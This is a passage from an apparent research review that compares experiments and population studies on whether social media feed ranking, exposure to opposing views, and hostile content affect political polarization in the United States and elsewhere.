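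Participants began to visit the websites of the outlets they were offered, even those from the other side. Compared with following outlets from their own side, following outlets from the other side reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 0.97 degrees on a warmth scale from 0 to 100. Levy also reports that this gap grew by 3.83 degrees in the United States between 1996 and 2016. Participants' opinions on issues in the news, such as tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, did not change detectably.

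Levy suggests that people learned why the other party thinks as it does. Suppose a supporter of gun control learns from a conservative outlet how long the police take to reach remote farms. If she gives this fact little weight, she will still support gun control. But she can now see why someone who gives it a lot of weight would oppose gun control, and she may think better of that person.

### Why the two results differ

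The experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Bail and colleagues | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Politicians, commentators, media, campaign groups | News outlets |
| Amount | 24 retweets a day for a month | Whatever Facebook showed over two months |
| Choice | Content unknown when people agreed | People saw the outlets and could decline |
| Comparison | No account to follow | Outlets from their own side |
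| Policy opinions | Republicans 0.11 standard deviations more conservative | No detectable change |
| Affective polarization | Not reported | 0.06 standard deviations lower |

The outcomes measured explain some of the apparent conflict. A person can become firmer in their views on taxes and still feel warmer towards people who disagree, so the two studies contradict each other only on policy opinions. The choice of sources is another plausible explanation. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, point out that Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. Such leaders are more polarized than ordinary voters, and Bail and colleagues suspect that some Republicans may have been reacting against elites. They also can't rule out that seeing more political content hardened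 people's views, whichever side it came from.

Choice may matter too. Someone who detests Fox News would probably have declined Levy's offer, whereas Bail and colleagues' participants agreed before they knew what they would see and then earned money for paying attention. Levy also compares the other side's outlets with people's own, so part of the 0.97 degrees could come from like-minded outlets making their followers colder towards the other party. That would still support the view that the mix of news affects feelings, but it would weaken the case for adding opposing views as a remedy.

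Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from the other side's outlets even when they followed those outlets, which is a filter bubble in the strict sense. Bakshy and colleagues had found that ranking had only a small effect, but they studied stories shared by friends, not posts from outlets. Levy calculates that if everyone saw equal amounts of news from both sides on Facebook, the warmth gap would shrink by 3.76 degrees, almost as much as it grew over two decades, but advises treating this figure with caution.

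The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues gives another reason for caution about the extrapolation. If the warmth gap has a standard deviation of about 35 degrees, the extrapolated fall of 3.76 degrees is 0.11 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues halved the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting content on Facebook and found no sign of a change approaching that size, though the two kinds of content remained unequal and the experiment changed all content, of which news was a small part. The effect that Levy measured directly, 0.97 degrees, is only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is small enough to be compatible with their results.

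### Does exposure to opponents backfire?

Bail and colleagues' finding became the best-known evidence for backfire, the recoil from opposing views on which Araújo's simulations depend.

Later evidence suggests that backfire is uncommon. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested news that should be likely to provoke backfire, but found few such effects. In 2018, Bail and colleagues had already noted that two studies failed to replicate earlier findings that corrections could strengthen people's false beliefs.

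The other experiments give little support to backfire as a general rule about how people respond to opponents. When Nyhan and colleagues raised the share of cross-cutting content by a third, affective polarization did not rise measurably. On the copy of YouTube, liberals and conservatives with balanced suggestions had more opposing videos to choose from than those with tilted ones. If such videos commonly backfired, the balanced group should have ended up more extreme, but where the groups differed significantly, the tilted group had moved toward the extremes. Backfire may still occur with particular messengers, such as the partisan politicians whom Republicans read in 2017.

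These experiments also don't show people moving towards the opinions they hear, as they do in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Participants who saw more content from the other side on Facebook kept roughly the same policy opinions. Over weeks or months, readers are better described as mostly keeping their opinions than as averaging them with those they encounter or moving further away from opposing views.

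### Steering YouTube towards news

Researchers can also change the mix without touching a platform's code, by changing the data its recommender has about a user. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to do this between November 2022 and January 2023. Every ten minutes while the browser was open, the extension played a news video out of sight in a background tab. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet, to signal to YouTube that the participant had a balanced interest in news.

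The extension recorded a normal week, played the videos for two weeks, then recorded for another week without playing them. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The researchers recruited 2,142 people, of whom 1,188 used YouTube enough to be included in the analysis.

In the group with background videos, news rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommendations and from 4.5% to 18.7% of videos watched. This group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, and a smaller difference persisted in the final week. The banner had no detectable effect. Recommendations also moved towards the political center, followed by the videos people chose, which remained more one-sided. Among very conservative participants, the average slant, where 0 is neutral, fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for recommendations and from 0.59 to 0.46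 for videos watched. The later figures are uncertain because fewer people were active in the final week.

Recommendations influenced viewing more than viewing influenced recommendations. When the news share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, the news share of viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day, while the reverse effect was 0.02 points. A platform can apparently change what people watch by changing what it recommends.

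Yu and colleagues found no effect of the additional news on affective polarization, political participation, belief in false claims or support for democratic norms. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their regressions relate survey answers to the number of news videos each person watched, holding the person's group constant. They therefore mostly compare people in the same group who chose to watch more or less news, which loses the advantage of random assignment. The additional viewing was also only about one video per active day for two weeks.

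### How much the null results exclude

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the filter bubble claim. If the political mix of a feed had a large effect on ordinary adults within weeks or months, Nyhan and colleagues would have seen it, and Levy probably would have too. However, most participants had held political views for years, and the Facebook study took place during a presidential election, when people are especially hard to persuade.

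Studies that measure averages can also miss a large effect on a small group. If a one-sided feed moved 1% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little for any of these studies to detect. The subgroups that Nyhan and colleagues examined were broad, and researchers would need to identify the most susceptible people before they could test them.

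Effects that build up slowly are even harder to judge. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their treatment worked differently on people who had joined Facebook recently, which counts slightly against the idea that long-time users had already absorbed the platform's influence. But almost nobody in the study was new to social media. The effects of political messages often fade within weeks, so multiplying a three-month effect by forty would not give a sound estimate of the effect of a decade on Facebook. However, an influence that recurs every day may not fade as the effect of a single advertisement does.

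The experiments provide little evidence about young people because they recruited adults. The average participant in the YouTube news experiment was 48. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by age among adults, but a fourteen-year-old forming political views for the first time may react differently from a voter of any age.

All these experiments also sorted content by political side, with little control over tone. Cutting content from like-minded sources on Facebook by a third removed only about one uncivil post a day, so the results hardly test the rival explanation that hostile posts drive polarization.

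## Experiments that rank down hostility or rank up common ground

Researchers can sort posts by political side automatically because they can infer a source's politics from its audience. Judging whether a post is hostile requires reading it, which language models can now do in the seconds a feed takes to load. Several teams have used these models to change the tone of real feeds.

### Reordering a feed in the browser

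When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests posts from X's server and receives a batch in the order X has chosen. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before the posts appear. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model scores them, and the server returns the posts in a new order. X doesn't have to agree to this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello argues that this alone would make the method important, since outsiders can now run experiments that only platforms could run before.

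The method has limits. Researchers receive only the posts the platform's ranking has already picked, although some extensions also insert posts collected elsewhere. Scoring posts slows the feed, which might annoy people, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount. Extensions also work only on websites. Martin Saveski, who helped develop the method, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that phone apps are technically more difficult.

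Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) first tried this kind of scoring in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, using a fixed feed that about 560 partisans read for around five minutes. Partisan animosity averaged 74.8 among people who saw the posts in order of engagement and 69.3 among those for whom GPT-4 had ranked antidemocratic and hostile posts lower, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same time reading.

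### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, applied the scoring to people's own feeds on X. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans between July 7 and August 14, 2024, a period when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump (Northeastern Global News, *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). They accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. In all, 1,256 people completed the study, two-thirds of them Democrats.

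The language model checked each political post for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- social distance from opponents
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

A post with at least four of these counted as antidemocratic or hostile ("hostile" from here on). Before the feeds changed, hostile posts made up 10.6% of all the posts participants saw and a third of the political ones.

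After three days with ordinary feeds, participants entered one of two seven-day experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In the second, with 529 people, it showed a random half extra hostile posts that fitted their own attitudes, taken from other participants' feeds. The control groups kept X's order. Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100, in short questions among the posts and in a survey the day after the experiment. The table shows differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

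| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

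Both next-day intervals almost reach zero, so neither result would be convincing alone, but they are stronger together because opposite treatments moved people in opposite directions. If the treatments are mirror images, combining the results gives an effect of 2.3 degrees, with an interval of about 0.8 to 3.8. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

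The change in warmth showed up in the next-day survey, but the changes in anger and sadness did not. Nobody measured warmth after that, so the change could have faded within a week. If a platform adopted such a ranking, however, users would keep seeing the re-ranked feed.

The two treatments had effects of similar size, though they changed the number of hostile posts by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first treatment therefore spared them about 15 hostile posts a day, and the second added about four. Adding a few attacks on opponents may have as large an effect as removing many, perhaps because the added posts were chosen to fit the reader's attitudes, but the intervals around the estimates are too wide to tell.

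Moving hostile posts down also reduced the amount of politics people saw. If other posts filled the gaps, the political share of the feed would have fallen from 32% to about 25%. Some of the extra warmth could come from seeing less politics overall. An experiment that replaced hostile political posts with civil ones would rule this out.

In the 2024 version, participants' reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, participants shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

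### Bridging-based ranking and four other alternatives

Jonathan Stray and a large group of academics extended the method to three platforms and several rankings at once. They held a contest for new ranking algorithms, and expert judges chose three entries. The organizers added two more, built on a tool from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for those two. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025.

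One of the winning entries, Diverse Approval, is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both political sides are likely to value. Engagement-based ranking adds up predicted reactions, so a post that one party loves and the other hates can beat a post that both quite like. Diverse Approval uses a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, and takes the lower rating as the post's score. A post rated 5 and 1 therefore scores 1 and ranks below a post rated 3 and 3, though both average 3. Only posts that score at least 3 qualify.

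X's Community Notes, which attaches user-written corrections to misleading posts, follows a similar principle. But it relies on ratings by users who normally disagree, whereas Stray and colleagues relied on the model's guesses and did not systematically check them.

The two rankings built on Jigsaw's tool judge tone instead of predicted approval. Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they show reasoning, respect, curiosity, compassion or shared interests, or tell a personal story. A second version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracts points:

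*score = constructive tone − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity*

Each term is an average of several classifiers' scores. Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and treating people as outsiders. Toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Each version moved posts an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

The other two contest winners add new content. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defy expectations about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News fills up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 reliable outlets on topics the user already reads about. Half the stories come from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right.

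The control group of about 2,700 people kept the platforms' own rankings, and each alternative ranking had 1,300 to 1,450 users. The table compares each alternative with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
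| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The measure of affective polarization combines ratings of warmth towards each party with how comfortable people say they are having friends from each. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations in the pooled results, with an interval of about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap in warmth between the two parties fell by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues mention this fall in their abstract directly after the significant result for the combined measure, but it is significant only at the 10% level, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees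 to a rise of 0.1.

People seem to have warmed slightly to the other party and cooled by about the same amount towards their own, although neither change is significant alone. About half of the apparent improvement may come from people liking their own side less.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for violence did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not change significantly either, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

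Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They answered questions about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that news is often unpleasant and that people may miss posts from accounts they chose to follow. The second is doubtful, because Diverse Approval also replaced such posts and had almost no effect on reported experience.

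The published pooled figures for time use seem to cover only the two Jigsaw-based rankings, since they match the figures for those two almost to the last digit. This is probably because the statistical model compares users only with others who share a starting date, and the researchers gave the control group the starting date of those two rankings. A simple average of all five rankings gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The directions are the same as in the published figures, but the increase on X is less than half as large, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X.

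### How much weight the pooled result can bear

The researchers had planned from the start to pool the five rankings, which guards against picking the best ones afterwards. Pooling tests whether alternatives designed by experts reduce polarization on average, but it can't show which ones work, and the data are too noisy to separate them. For example, Uprank Bridging had a significant effect only in the version that also ranked toxic posts down, but the two versions do not differ significantly from each other.

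All five estimates point towards less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of ranking might help. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all five comparisons use the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every alternative ranking would appear to reduce polarization.

The results also call for caution because the researchers registered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests requires a P value below 0.005. The published figures imply P values of about 0.02 for the decline in affective polarization and about 0.002 for the worsening of reported experience. By that standard, the worsening of experience is better established than the decline in polarization.

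More than 255,000 people began the screening questions and 17,095 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Slightly more than half of those answered a later one. These losses probably didn't bias the comparison much, because everyone kept an ordinary feed for at least the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have caused people to leave in the first few days, and later survey completion did not differ between the groups. But the results describe only people who use social media on a computer and are willing to keep a research extension installed for months.

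The description of the experiment as six months long also needs qualifying. The Jigsaw-based rankings began on September 6, and the other three began in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. The follow-up surveys were in the week before the November election and in mid-January. Some people had therefore used a changed Facebook feed for barely a week when they answered the first survey, and nobody had used a new ranking for more than about 19 weeks by the second. Since 5,700 people answered in November and 3,739 in January, the pooled result probably reflects the shorter exposure more.

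However, the extension reached only a small part of people's social media use. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, while half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. A ranking that also covered phones might have a larger effect, but not necessarily ten times larger, because the effect of additional posts may level off.

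### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to users, so researchers don't need an extension there. Several members of Stray's team are now working on tools for such feeds, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. William Brady and colleagues have already tested custom Bluesky feeds in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). Between September and December 2024, they randomly assigned about 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-based, chronological, or new "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks. The new feed gave less weight to extreme and very prolific users and to toxic posts, and more weight to constructive posts.

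Brady and colleagues were mainly interested in perceived norms, meaning what people believe others do and approve of. A user who sees a feed full of insults may conclude that everyone is hostile and that hostility is acceptable, without becoming more hostile. Each week, participants estimated how much of Bluesky's content was toxic politics and how appropriate other users would find posting it. They also said how appropriate they found it themselves, which let the researchers check these beliefs about others.

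The engagement-based feed contained 5.1% more posts about political groups, morality or emotion than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more after it. Moral outrage was up to 79% more common after the election. The new feed reduced such content by 6% to 7% compared with the engagement-based feed.

Engagement-based ranking also made people about 5 points less accurate at judging what others approve of. Participants underestimated other users' tolerance of toxic politics, which is the opposite of what a theory of exaggerated hostility would predict. After the election, people with this feed also estimated the two parties' dislike of each other about 3.5 to 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

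With the new feed, users judged more accurately what others approve of, but the dislike they perceived between the parties did not fall significantly. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the new feed did not hurt users' overall experience, and that engagement-based ranking reduced enjoyment after the election.

These results concern people's beliefs about others more than their own hostility. Participants' own political hostility rose slightly but not significantly with the engagement-based feed, and their views on issues did not become detectably more or less extreme. Brady and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as those of Stray's rankings.

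In a controlled experiment presented at the computing conference CHI in 2026, Jason Burton and colleagues compared ways of selecting content for groups of people. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that alternatives to engagement-driven selection can make users' beliefs more accurate and less polarized. This is evidence that curation can affect what a group believes, but it doesn't show that the effect would be the same on a platform where people arrive with firm political loyalties.

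### Tone and political mix on one scale

The gap between how warmly people feel towards the two parties provides a common scale. Its standard deviation is 35 degrees in Stray and colleagues' data. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, so putting their result on this scale requires assuming that feelings towards people's own party stayed the same. Negative numbers in the table mean less polarization.

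| Experiment | Change to the feed | Change in the gap (degrees) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts | −2.1 (−4.1 to −0.2) | −0.06 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more hostile posts | +2.5 (0.2 to 4.8) | +0.07 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | −1.5 (−3.0 to 0.1) | −0.04 |
| Levy | News outlets from the other side instead of one's own | −1.0 | −0.03 |
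| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | Not detectable, probably under 3.5 | Under 0.10 |

The researchers often convert these effects into years. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two degrees with three years of change in the United States. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with two and a half years, based on the gap growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. Degrees are a safer unit because the conversion depends heavily on which trend the researchers choose. At Levy's figure of 3.83 degrees over twenty years, or only 0.19 a year, the same 1.5 degrees would equal about eight years.

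Tone is likely to matter more than the political mix, because affective polarization is a feeling and a post that makes readers angry at the other party acts on it directly. Posts from the other side might be friendly, dull or insulting, so showing more of them can give readers more reasons both to like opponents and to despise them. Cutting like-minded content is similarly imprecise, because it removes harmless posts along with attacks on opponents. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of comments, Walter Quattrociocchi argues that this is why changing the ideological mix often has little effect, while targeting animosity has a measurable one.

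The amount of hostility removed also differed greatly. Facebook users in Nyhan and colleagues' treatment saw about one fewer uncivil post a day, whereas X users in Piccardi and colleagues' saw about 15 fewer hostile ones. "Uncivil" and "hostile" don't mean quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to explain why only one study detected a change. A small reduction in hostility would also explain why Facebook's chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization. It nearly halved the share of uncivil posts, but they made up only about 3% of the ranked feed.

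The evidence that tone matters more than political mix is still indirect. Nyhan and colleagues' data can't rule out effects as small as those in the first three rows, so the experiments don't contradict one another. Add News, which changed the sources of posts and did not rank hostile ones down, had the largest estimated effect of Stray's five rankings. The experiments also ran on different platforms in different years. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok. To compare tone and mix properly, researchers would have to change the tone for some users of one platform and the political mix for others, in the same weeks and for the same number of posts.

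## Population trends and effects that experiments on individuals miss

The experiments covered so far changed the feeds of scattered volunteers for a few months at most. Polarization in a whole population reflects everyone's feeds over many years, along with everything else that happened in politics in that time. If platforms were a main cause of rising polarization, it should have risen fastest among the people who use them most, and sped up as platforms spread from country to country.

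### Polarization by age

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, compared American age groups because age strongly predicts internet use. In 2012, 80% of people aged 18 to 39 used social media, while fewer than 20% of those aged 75 and over did. They combined nine previously proposed measures of polarization into an index. The measures include the gap in warmth towards the two parties, how often people vote for the same party for president and the House of Representatives, and how closely their views on seven questions match their party.

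Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those under 40. The later, published version of the study adds the 2016 election. According to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), affective polarization grew three times as fast among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39. Yet fewer than 40% of the older group got information about the 2016 campaign online, compared with more than 75% of the younger group.

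In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, the same researchers point out that the kind of person who is online changes from year to year, so directly comparing internet users with non-users could mislead. They therefore also predicted each person's internet use from traits such as age, education and race. Again, the groups least likely to be online polarized most.

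These results rule out the simplest version of the claim, that using the internet polarizes people and little else does, but the internet may still have polarized its users. Something else clearly raised polarization among older people, and if it affected the young less, the internet could account for the young group's entire rise of 0.05. Even then, the internet would be a minor cause of the national increase.

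Platforms may also affect people who never use them. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2017), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro mention that young people polarized by the internet could influence older people, and that media outlets or politicians could take more extreme positions in response to the young. They judge that these indirect effects would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the primary driver of polarization.

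An influence that spread equally to everyone would explain why polarization grew among non-users, but not why it grew more among them than among users. The influence would also have to affect older people more strongly. That could happen if, for example, politicians learned to be combative on Twitter and older people then watched them on television. But the platform would then be polarizing people by changing how politicians behave, not through filter bubbles.

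### Trends over time and across countries

*Internet social media and political polarisation*, a VoxEU article by one of the study's researchers, notes that a similar index climbed steadily from 1972 to 2016, with no break when the internet arrived. It also describes a study in which Lelkes and colleagues compared places where state laws made it easier or harder to lay broadband cables. They found that broadband modestly increased affective polarization, but doubted that it was the primary cause, since the rise began at least two decades before most people were online.

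*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that, in causal studies from established democracies, internet and social media use generally increased polarization. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that people wrongly see social media as a primary cause of problems such as polarization. Both can be right, because social media can add to polarization without being a main reason for its growth.

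Comparing countries provides a further test. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) combined 149 surveys to track affective polarization in twelve countries. In the United States, the gap in warmth grew from 27.4 points out of 100 in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table gives the average change per decade in each country.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
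|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

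Over the whole period, affective polarization fell in half the countries, even though the internet spread in all of them. In an earlier draft covering nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) concluded that the pattern fits causes distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, better than causes many countries share. They are more cautious in the published version.

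The last two columns give a reason for caution, though the evidence for a common turning point around 2000 is thin. After 2000 the trend was upward in ten of the twelve countries, and it was higher than before in every country except Switzerland. A shared cause that arrived around then could produce this pattern. In the United States, affective polarization grew more than three times as fast as before, an acceleration that doesn't show in the broader index, which rose steadily. But the change is statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden, and several of the later trends rest on three to five surveys. The year 2000 is also too early for social media, since Facebook did not exist until 2004.

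Boxell and colleagues also checked whether polarization grew more in countries where more people had started to get news online, and found no significant relationship. The only factor they found to be significantly related to it was polarization among politicians. With twelve countries, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so the test would miss a moderate relationship. And if platforms divide voters by first dividing politicians, that influence would appear in these data as an effect of politicians.

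### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Population trends can't separate the effect of platforms from everything else that changed in the same years. Experiments that pay a random group to leave a platform can isolate its effect on the people who take part. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news, were less polarized and reported higher well-being.

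*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger version, run as part of the project with Meta. The participants used one of the platforms for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. They paid the others $25 to stay off it for the first week only, so the groups differed for five weeks. Because some people logged back in, the researchers adjusted their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely.

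The table gives the effects of leaving in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the later study reports them. An asterisk marks the one significant result.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,897 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Polarization on issues | −0.10* | no more than 0.04 either way | no more than 0.04 either way |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |

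The two studies had different results on issues. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook makes little difference in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics elsewhere, or that the choice of issues affected the results. Chance may also have inflated the earlier, smaller study's estimate.

The results on affective polarization are more consistent. All three estimates suggest less hostility, though none is significant after correction for the number of outcomes. If the two samples from 2020 are independent, averaging their estimates gives −0.03 with an interval of about −0.05 to −0.01, which suggests a real but small effect. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the average reduction after five weeks away is equal to roughly a year and a half of growth.

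These experiments test the effect of the whole platform rather than its ranking alone. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses friends' posts, groups and advertisements, any of which could cause a change. A small overall effect can also hide larger effects that cancel each other out. In 2020, people who left Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at telling real news events from invented ones, but may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories. Ranking could likewise make users more hostile while their friends' posts make them less so.

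People who leave one platform shift some of their time to others. Those who left Facebook spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, replacing almost a quarter of the time they would have spent on Facebook's app. Those who left Instagram replaced about half of the time they would have spent there.

The participants were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, fewer than 53,000 agreed to take part and were willing to leave the platform for the money offered. The people most absorbed in political arguments may well have refused. Leaving also ends exposure to the ranked feed, but it may not undo any lasting effects of that feed.

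### When one feed changes and the others don't

The researchers add that removing Facebook from everyone's life could have effects that removing it from a few people's lives does not. This is partly because people influence one another. A participant who leaves Facebook, or who gets a calmer feed, still talks to friends whose feeds haven't changed.

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, each feel 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Half of this gap rubs off from the friend:

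*gap = 20 + ½ × friend's gap*

A new ranking lowers the 20 to 19 for anyone who uses it.

| Who gets the new ranking | Ana's gap | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Only Ana | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Both | 38.0 | 38.0 |

If researchers give the new ranking only to Ana and use Ben as the control, they find a difference of about 0.7 degrees, roughly a third of the 2-degree drop in each gap when both friends get it. Ben's old feed limits Ana's change, and some of her change spreads to Ben, making his gap smaller than it would have been if neither had the new ranking.

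In a large network, a few thousand participants barely affect the control group, but their own friends still hold them back. If Ana has many friends outside the experiment, her gap falls by about 1 degree. If everyone gets the new ranking, her friends' gaps fall too, then hers falls further, and so on:

*1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 degrees*

In general, the effect of changing everyone's feed equals the effect of changing one person's feed divided by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of each person's gap that comes from friends. Changing everyone's feed has an effect a quarter larger than changing one person's when *s* = 0.2, and ten times as large when *s* = 0.9. In Chitra and Musco's network model, people take nearly all of their expressed opinions from others, which helps explain why changes to the whole network have such large effects.

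The experiments on Facebook and X did not measure *s* for hostility between parties, so nobody can use this formula to correct their results. The value of *s* may be negative if people react to hostile friends by becoming more tolerant, in which case experiments on individuals overstate the full effect. To measure the full effect, a platform operator would have to change the feeds of whole groups of connected users, such as everyone in certain towns, and compare them with similar groups elsewhere.

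### What writers learn from ranking

Changing a few thousand readers' feeds also gives the people who write posts no reason to write differently. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that research on persuasion misses how ranking changes what people post. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn which ones, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Short experiments could therefore find little persuasion even if ranking does serious harm, because participants in every group read posts by writers who have already adapted to it.

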